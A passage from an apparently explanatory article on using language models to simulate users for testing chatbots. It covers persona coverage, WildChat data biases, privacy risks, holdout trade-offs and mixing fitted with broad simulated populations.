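| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 40% | 56% | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Generic personas lowered coverage for four of the five simulators tested, even though the team had picked personas suited to coding. Sampled attributes raised coverage for all five, but the gain for GPT-5-mini was small, which suggests that the right mix of attributes isn't enough if a model can't reflect them in its behavior. Even the best simulated populations missed about a fifth of the clusters. Their divergence from people was still around ten times the baseline divergence that Mehri and colleagues measured between groups of real users, though the two setups differ somewhat.

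### What human data costs

A population built from one dataset has the same skews as that dataset's users. The WildChat users behind *RealUserSim* are mostly under 35, and only 38 profiles belong to people known or estimated to be 55 or older. Many of the ages were guessed by a program that, when checked, chose the right age bracket 56% of the time. About a fifth of the conversations are about entertainment and media, so a profile may describe how someone asks for a story but not how they return a product.

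Filtering adds its own bias. Zhu and colleagues kept only English conversations with GPT-4o that had at least three substantive turns, which excludes people who gave up after one or two messages. A developer would especially want to know about those customers. *Mine, Sample, Render* also uses WildChat for both building and testing. Its test conversations are new but come from the same source, so success on them doesn't show that the simulated users resemble a shop's customers.

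Using human data also creates a privacy risk, which depends on how closely the simulator copies individuals. WildChat's publishers removed personal information, but a profile in *RealUserSim* can put a user's own phrases next to their age, education, gender and location, so someone who knows the user might recognize them. Sampled attributes reveal less, although a rare combination could still identify someone. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), another study that uses WildChat, plans to release labels and conversation identifiers but not the text of the conversations.

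Building with human data also leaves fewer people for testing. If a developer recruits 300 people and builds with 200 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the remaining 100 has a habit found in 1 in 100 people, compared with 5% for all 300. As a compromise, the developer can divide the people into five groups, build five populations that each leave out a different group, and test each population against the group it left out. The developer can then build the final population from everyone. The five tests show how well the procedure works, but the final population itself remains untested.

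Fitting a population to human data can also remove rare behavior that the population already had. A habit found in 1 in 500 people has a 67% chance of being absent from recordings of 200 people. A broad population made without human data might include the habit, but importance weights based on those recordings would give it zero weight. The search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* would tend to remove it too, because the second half of its error formula penalizes personas that are far from everyone in the data.

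A developer can guard against this by mixing the two populations, for example by drawing 90% of simulated customers from the fitted population and 10% from the broad one. If the fitted population matches human behavior, the importance weights that correct for the mixture can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The effective sample size of 1,000 conversations is then at least 900, and the roughly 100 conversations drawn from the broad population can still reveal failures that the developer would have no reason to look for based on the recordings.
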